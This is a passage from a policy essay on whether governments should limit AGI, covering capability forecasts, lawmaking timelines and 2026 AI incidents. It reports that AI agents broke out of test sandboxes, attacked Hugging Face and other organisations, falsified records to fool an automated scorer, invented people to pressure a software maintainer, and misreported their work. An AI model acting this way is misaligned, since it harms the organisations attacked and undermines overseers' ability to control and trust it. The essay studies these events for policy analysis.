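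The companies' warnings are better evidence about the dangers of AI than about how governments should respond. Anthropic and OpenAI can study unreleased models, so they may know of dangers before anyone else does. They have no similar advantage in judging which rules serve the public, and each has a large financial interest in the answer. Their warnings can also serve as advertising, as OpenAI's apology for the Hugging Face attack did. A government can treat the warnings as a reason to investigate without letting the companies help draft the rules. The AI Safety Connect statement takes a similar approach, calling for independent auditors who choose what to test.

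Companies also use their influence to loosen rules. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the US administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. When Huang resigned in November 2026, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Huang's opposition to new AI laws also suits Nvidia. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, stocks fell on the prospect of slower AI expansion, which could reduce demand for advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times. If self-interest is a reason to discount Amodei's support for rules, the same applies to Huang's opposition.

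### The power to enforce

Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger is that superintelligence ends up in too few hands. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong. He expects that if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, in cybersecurity, he thinks one person with a superintelligent system could break into almost anything, but that if such systems were widespread, they would be used to repair the world's weaknesses. He therefore considers companies that train powerful models and keep them for themselves the most dangerous case, and thinks that restricting capabilities leads to "centralization and lack of checks and balances".

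This is a serious objection to a law that lets a few licensed companies build superintelligence and denies it to everyone else. It applies less directly to a ban that binds everyone, because nobody would have the superintelligent lawyer. But officials would still have to enforce the ban. Aguirre's licensing scheme would give them control over AI chips, which they could use to favour allies, silence critics or keep the most capable systems for themselves. A ban on particular uses, enforced in ordinary courts, would require far less power.

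Platformer objects that Zuckerberg has turned AI safety into a question of who holds power and ignored whether anyone can control the systems. Sharing superintelligence among billions of people does not help if none of them can control it. Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, developers must have solved alignment. But such wide use would not prove this, because people can rely on a product for years before its worst flaw appears, especially if the product is a deceptive agent.

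Having no AI limits also leaves governments with a great deal of power and fewer rules about how to use it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, Scribner reports. Officials feared that users could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and they relied on export-control law because America has no AI safety law, according to The Straits Times. The ban, which lasted a couple of weeks, may have been justified. But Anthropic had a difficult relationship with the administration, and no AI statute specified in advance which test result would lead to a shutdown. Trump later cited the action against Anthropic while arguing that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs.

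A published limit could reduce that discretion. Lawmakers could define the forbidden result, have one body run the tests and another enforce the law, and let companies appeal to a court. These safeguards would make a domestic limit on releases less open to abuse than the improvised power the government used in June, though they would not make a worldwide system of chip controls harmless.

Zuckerberg's essay also contains an argument for one limit on all companies. He writes that a self-improving AI system with a fraction of the world's computing power could end up with more effective intelligence than everyone else combined. He also thinks any company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind, so competition pushes them all towards the outcome he fears. A limit on recursive self-improvement that covered every company would relieve that pressure and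 help to preserve the balance of power he wants. Zuckerberg instead proposes that companies build enough computing power to compete in self-improvement but use most of it to serve people. Meta has committed to this, but the commitment is voluntary, and by his own reasoning a rival that devoted more computing power to self-improvement could overtake the companies that kept to it.

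## How soon AGI might come and how long governments take to set limits

Premise 1 holds if AGI could arrive before an effective limit on it is in place. Most public debate is about when AGI will arrive, which nobody can know in advance. The speed of lawmaking gets less attention, although the dates of past laws are on record.

### What the capability trends measure

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives each model a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on many of them. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, not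 to how long the model runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks, on which GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of more than five hours. The doubling time was still about seven months since 2019, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days, so part of the apparent speed depends on which tasks METR chooses.

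By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test to measure accurately. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In a March note, METR (2026) also estimated that errors in the task lengths might make the best models' true horizons about 30 per cent shorter, with a possible range from nothing to 60 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 30 per cent error amounts to only two months of progress. The test's upper limit is a more serious problem, because METR can no longer tell whether the trend is continuing.

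The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one of them. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the best score at 161 and the rate of increase at 15 points a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate from Epoch's data which implies that ten times as much training computation adds about 15 points. The best models therefore improve each year by about as much as they would from a tenfold increase in training computation with unchanged methods. This progress is fast, but no score on the index marks the start of AGI.

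### Self-sustaining acceleration

Both trends could become poor guides if AI speeds up AI research enough. Cunningham and his eight co-authors ask whether AI could reach a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if companies add no more researchers or computing power. They mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it so differently. Automating all AI research would not guarantee such an acceleration, because fully automated research could still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

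In their calculation, three effects multiply, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capabilities > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, which makes the return about 1. They put the effect of better algorithms on capabilities, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at about 6.5. The effect of capabilities on research productivity must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15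 per cent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, and reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they expect each point now adds more than it used to.

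The result is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster since AI agents began doing some of the work, which would raise the threshold again. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

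Other evidence that AI is speeding up research comes mostly from the companies, including Anthropic's measure of how much of its research Claude leads. In one Anthropic comparison from April 2026, Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth suggests OpenAI finds the agents' work valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster research has become.

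Bottlenecks are the best reason to doubt an acceleration in AI progress. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. An AI researcher that thinks faster would still have to wait for a free machine to test its ideas. AI may also improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, but not at choosing what to study. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall, because a program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double in speed. Politics could also limit progress. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

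### Why forecasts of AGI differ by decades

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The dates in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) come from a survey in April and May. The AI Futures Project builds a mathematical model and adjusts the results by judgement. Thomas Kwa made a simpler model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, and the Metaculus dates come from its question list on 26 July.

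| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80 per cent likely | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | Mid-2028 as of April 2026; the group's forecasts have since become slightly earlier |
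| METR, Thomas Kwa | AI can do 99 per cent of AI research and development | Current growth in computing power and algorithms broadly continues | 2032 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long conversation test, exams and coding problems, and assembles a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes an easier set of tests, with no robotics | None | August 2028 |

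Much of the spread in these dates comes from forecasters using different milestones. Kokotajlo's date, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is for the automation of coding. His group has a separate milestone for AGI, which is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about every desk job in the economy and adds a limit on cost. Metaculus's main definition includes a robotics requirement. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that this might delay the date because robotics lags behind other AI. But a system could meet Metaculus's definition without being able to do most remote jobs or have new scientific insights.

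The AI Futures Project assumes that no government slows AI down, while the Institute's experts allow for the possibility that governments might, so someone could accept both forecasts. A government deciding whether to set limits needs a forecast that assumes it won't, because a forecast that already includes the effect of those limits could make them seem unnecessary.

Forecasters also disagree about how to extend a curve into the future. The original AI Futures model relied on time horizons, and one of its 33 parameters controlled whether each doubling of the horizon was easier than the one before. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a team of engineers, and the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite length would be enough.

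It has therefore added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. In a simple version of the second method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters and admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

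The forecasters agree much more about what AI will do next than about AGI. The Institute asked when a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, close to the AI Futures Project's dates for automated coding. So most of the disagreement must be about whether skill at software leads quickly to skill at everything else. AI researchers also disagree about this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how many people hold each view.

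Judging by their short-term forecasts, the Institute's panel seems too cautious and the AI Futures Project too bold. The panel's median experts and superforecasters expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of just over three hours. The AI Futures Project calculates that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* described. AGI may therefore arrive between the dates the two groups forecast, though success at predicting test results is weak evidence of skill at predicting AGI.

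### Three lead times

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament added duties for such models to its version of the Act in June 2023. Parliament and the member states reached a deal that December, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain uses applied from February 2025, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. About half of that time passed after the deal, while companies and regulators prepared.

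California passed a law much faster, but only after a stricter bill failed. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In January 2025, Wiener introduced a weaker bill, which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It mainly makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after Wiener introduced it but almost two years after his first bill. Disclosure may be easier to agree on. Field and colleagues' interviewees were split over red lines, but almost all favoured transparency.

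Treaties can take far longer. Negotiators in Geneva set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980 and finished the text in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997, 17 years after the group began, even though everyone already knew what chemical weapons were and what they did. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile only in 2023. Governments can move faster when they have prepared. American, British and Soviet negotiators, who had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958, settled the text of a partial ban in under two weeks in July 1963. It took effect that October.

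### Eighteen days in June

The June restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 took far less time because it needed no new law. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from wide release in April because of its skill at cyberattacks, and later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. In an essay in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

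On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give any foreign person access to them. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter came only ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing.

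Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic switched off both for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, as EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, warned other developers that they might also need ways to check nationality. Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its security concern, in a statement carried in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The government also did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted.

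The department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to selected trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. It ended the restriction on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), 18 days after imposing it.

A government can therefore take a model off the market in a day, but only in favourable conditions. One domestic company controlled both models, and export-control law already gave officials the power to act. The letter was also much weaker than the limits the *Global Call* asks for, because it bound only one company and did not forbid it to train a more capable model. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Writing that law would take months or years, but officials could then use it as quickly as they used export controls in June.

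### What grows while a law is in preparation

Suppose a law takes 36 months from proposal to enforcement. If time horizons double every four months, close to METR's figure for the period since 2023, they would double nine times before enforcement, a 512-fold increase. If they double every seven months, as they have since 2019, they would grow about 35-fold. Over the 63 months that the EU needed, the slower trend would also produce a 512-fold increase.

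Neither figure shows how close AI is to AGI, because nobody knows how much more progress AGI requires. Multiplying a 16-hour horizon by 35 gives 560 hours, or more than three months of full-time work, and multiplying it by 512 gives about four years. A system that could complete half of the four-year software projects it attempted would be extraordinary, but it might still fail at work that METR doesn't test. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If the gap is still a hundredfold, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software has a horizon of about ten minutes on visual computer tasks. After 36 months, that horizon would be between 6 and 82 hours, depending on the doubling time.

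METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and software can score them, whereas real work often depends on other people and unwritten knowledge. The 512-fold growth also depends on the choice of scale. At 15 points a year, the ECI would rise from 161 to 206 over the same 36 months.

The multiples show how quickly a rule can go out of date. If a legislature wrote a task length or test score into a bill, many ordinary models would probably exceed it by the time the law took effect. The EU had a more basic version of this problem, since its first draft did not address the kind of model that later worried people most.

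### Short timelines or slow governments

If governments started work in January 2027, a law that followed California's timetable would take effect around the start of 2028. One that followed the EU's would be enforceable in spring 2032, and a treaty that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would come into force in early 2044.

The case for starting on such a treaty does not depend on expecting AGI soon. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. On this forecast, the chance that AGI arrives before the treaty is between 20 and 40 per cent, which is too large to disregard.

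For a law on the EU's timetable, the answer depends more on the forecast. Kwa's and Metaculus's main median dates fall in the same year as enforcement, and Kokotajlo expects automated coding several years earlier. By the Institute's figures, the chance of AGI by then is below 20 per cent. For a law that takes one year, a delay of a few months is dangerous only if the shortest forecasts are right, and those mostly concern automated coding or the easier tests rather than full AGI.

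Governments may need less time than they have in the past, since a legislature that felt threatened would probably work faster than the EU did. But officials may learn of a new ability late. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research skills for internal use. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before it announced the model. The deadline for capping computing power may also come before AGI does, if Miotti is right about how soon monitoring could fail. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would give governments extra time only against harms that require wide use.

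Governments need to act urgently only if AGI is near or laws take a long time to pass, and slow lawmaking would not matter if AGI were impossible or centuries away. Slow lawmaking is a reason to start negotiations and give regulators legal powers early, while leaving technical details open because nobody can describe the systems of 2032 or 2044. Settling those details now is urgent only if AGI is near, and even then governments have to weigh what they might learn by waiting.

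## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about human control

Premise 2 is that AGI could cause irreversible harm, including loss of control. Nobody can test this on AGI, but in 2026 several less capable systems broke into the computers of real organisations without permission. In September, government leaders cited such events in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Most of the evidence comes from the companies and testers whose precautions failed.

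### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

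From 8 July, agents got round both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

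According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained full administrator access to a cluster on 19 July. OpenAI says they did not affect customer data.

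Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records to check how they got it, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so these agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had.

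The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, though some only briefly. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Some agents also falsified parts of their records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small trials. Agents that explained why they wanted to alter their records said they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people.

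OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. One of its teams noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an earlier version of the board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Engineers wiped that board in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, and agents set up a new one within a day or so of the tests restarting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

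The independent investigation has limits too. The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, most of them extremely long. They had to give much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

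### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic had also run the tests without the monitoring and filters it uses in its products.

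Three models were responsible, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Mythos then used to get further into the company's systems. Mythos had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The newest, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that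 the company was real.

When Anthropic wrote its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these breaches might never have been discovered.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, found a third set of cases in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had to escape. It had also disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks and had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

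In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. AISI found no resulting harm. It ended every run within an hour of raising the alarm.

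Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was. But the rate differed greatly between models, which the average across all 122 runs does not show. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI counted none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

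### A release that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it at the end of September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it sometimes used outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

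The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within limits. Customers want an agent that finishes the job, so developers have a commercial reason to strengthen persistence, the trait that caused trouble in July. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack for persistence. OpenAI's decision to shelve the newer model also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies will hold back AI they can't control well enough to sell. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse at staying within limits and to keep refining the underlying system.

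### Warning shots or badly run tests

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agreed in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one people get. On this view, systems well short of AGI already go beyond their instructions, and more capable ones will do the same with worse results.

Others see the incidents as misconfigured tests and ordinary security failures that people found and stopped. Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software around the model). Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a publicity stunt. That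 is hard to believe of the OpenAI case. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught the attack and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. AISI also has less reason to seek publicity, since it has no AI model to sell.

If the incidents were warning shots, unauthorised behaviour should become more frequent or more harmful as models improve, even when the task is possible and the rules are clear. If bad tests were to blame, this behaviour should mostly disappear once testers cut off internet access, remove impossible tasks and turn on the monitoring.

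Later simulations by AISI support the warning-shot reading. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes continued after AISI had told it that anything not listed was off limits. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. But when Astra continued, it broke an explicit rule, and AISI had given the agents in its July runs no such rule.

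Other evidence suggests that more capable models do not always behave worse. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target, though three isolated incidents are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI created an evaluation after the incident and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. The same model can therefore be much more or less dangerous depending on how people set it up. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe off-limits systems had both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of the probing. Developers can change what they reward, so greater capability need not bring more of this behaviour.

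Bad testing gave the agents the opportunity to overstep, but it doesn't fully explain why they did. In some of AISI's runs, agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to do the task properly. OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly sealed testing environment through flaws that nobody had known about. An agent had already behaved similarly during training, outside any cybersecurity test. On 8 May, while working on a spreadsheet, it could not open some linked files and tried unsuccessfully to break through its internet restrictions.

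People found and stopped some of these incidents, but not all of them. AISI's staff reacted quickly, and a volunteer maintainer kept out the malicious code. But at OpenAI, most of the attacking agents, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, before Hugging Face cut off access. The investigators don't know why so many stopped at once, so they can't credit anyone with stopping them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running that kind of monitoring on those tests.

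A later incident suggests that the repairs helped OpenAI detect escapes faster but did not fully prevent them. On 20 September, two months after the company began tightening its defences, an agent it was training offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery. The response, however, was slower than OpenAI's August standard for its most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false. It isn't clear whether OpenAI put this alert in that category.

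### From overstepping a task to losing control

None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. An agent can exceed its instructions while people can still stop it, as they did in July. For a single overstep to grow into the harm in premise 2, the system would need a reason to keep avoiding correction and somewhere to run that its developer could not switch off. It would also have to defeat every later attempt to remove it.

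There is little evidence so far that AI models are motivated to avoid correction. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the agents at OpenAI were mostly trying to get a passing score. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted this and waited. But their goals did drift. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, and some sought access and credentials simply because these might prove useful to the group. Bengio's argument about self-preservation starts from a similar idea, that access and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. The July agents applied this idea to access, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators describe them applying it to continued operation by trying to stop OpenAI from ending their runs.

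The systems did not put themselves beyond their developers' reach either. Anthropic states that Claude never copied itself out of the test environment. OpenAI's list of what its agents took includes credentials, code and private data but no copy of a model. The agents worked through other organisations' computers, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines, so ending the runs stopped the agents. Ending the runs would not stop a system that could copy itself to outside computers and pay for its own electricity and processing.

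The evidence on whether people can reliably clean up afterwards is more worrying. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything involving that family of research models, then found another version still in use on 29 July. The company did regain control, but it needed several attempts, even though the agents had made little effort to hide from people.

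How strongly these events support premise 2 depends on whether future models will gain the abilities these ones lacked and still tend to overstep. Better models will probably be better at hiding and at running on other computers, since both require general computer skills. Their tendency to overstep is harder to predict, because it depends on training methods that developers are now changing. Someone who thinks those changes will work can accept what happened in July and still reject premise 2, while someone who expects them to fail cannot yet point to a system that tried to escape human control as an end in itself.

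Rare behaviour also matters more as companies run more agents. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved a breach. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 breaches. This is not a forecast, because most runs outside testing have better safeguards, but it shows why a low rate per run is only modestly reassuring. However frequent breaches become, each counts as the harm in premise 2 only if it is irreversible.

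The most useful missing evidence is whether the July agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to answer that question, and to establish whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address that cause. The METR and Redwood investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered none of these questions. The investigators also could not run new experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it for safety.

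## Whether to set limits before the evidence is in

Before restricting a whole industry, a government could reasonably want to know what the July agents would have done in other circumstances. Premise 3 is that waiting to find out risks acting too late. People who study technology policy were arguing about this problem long before AGI became a concern.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control while it is new, but that people then know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The cost rises because companies, workers and customers come to depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

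*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the strongest form of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators can predict much of the pollution from a new industrial process, for example, because they already understand the chemistry. Regulation usually came late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but it eventually brought the harm under control. Nuclear power is harder to analyse because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, and Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma most clearly. Yet a few competent organisations run the reactors, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and the harm has been far smaller than critics feared. Even the Chernobyl disaster is projected to cause roughly 4,000 early deaths, fewer than American coal-fired power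 stations caused in 2010 alone.

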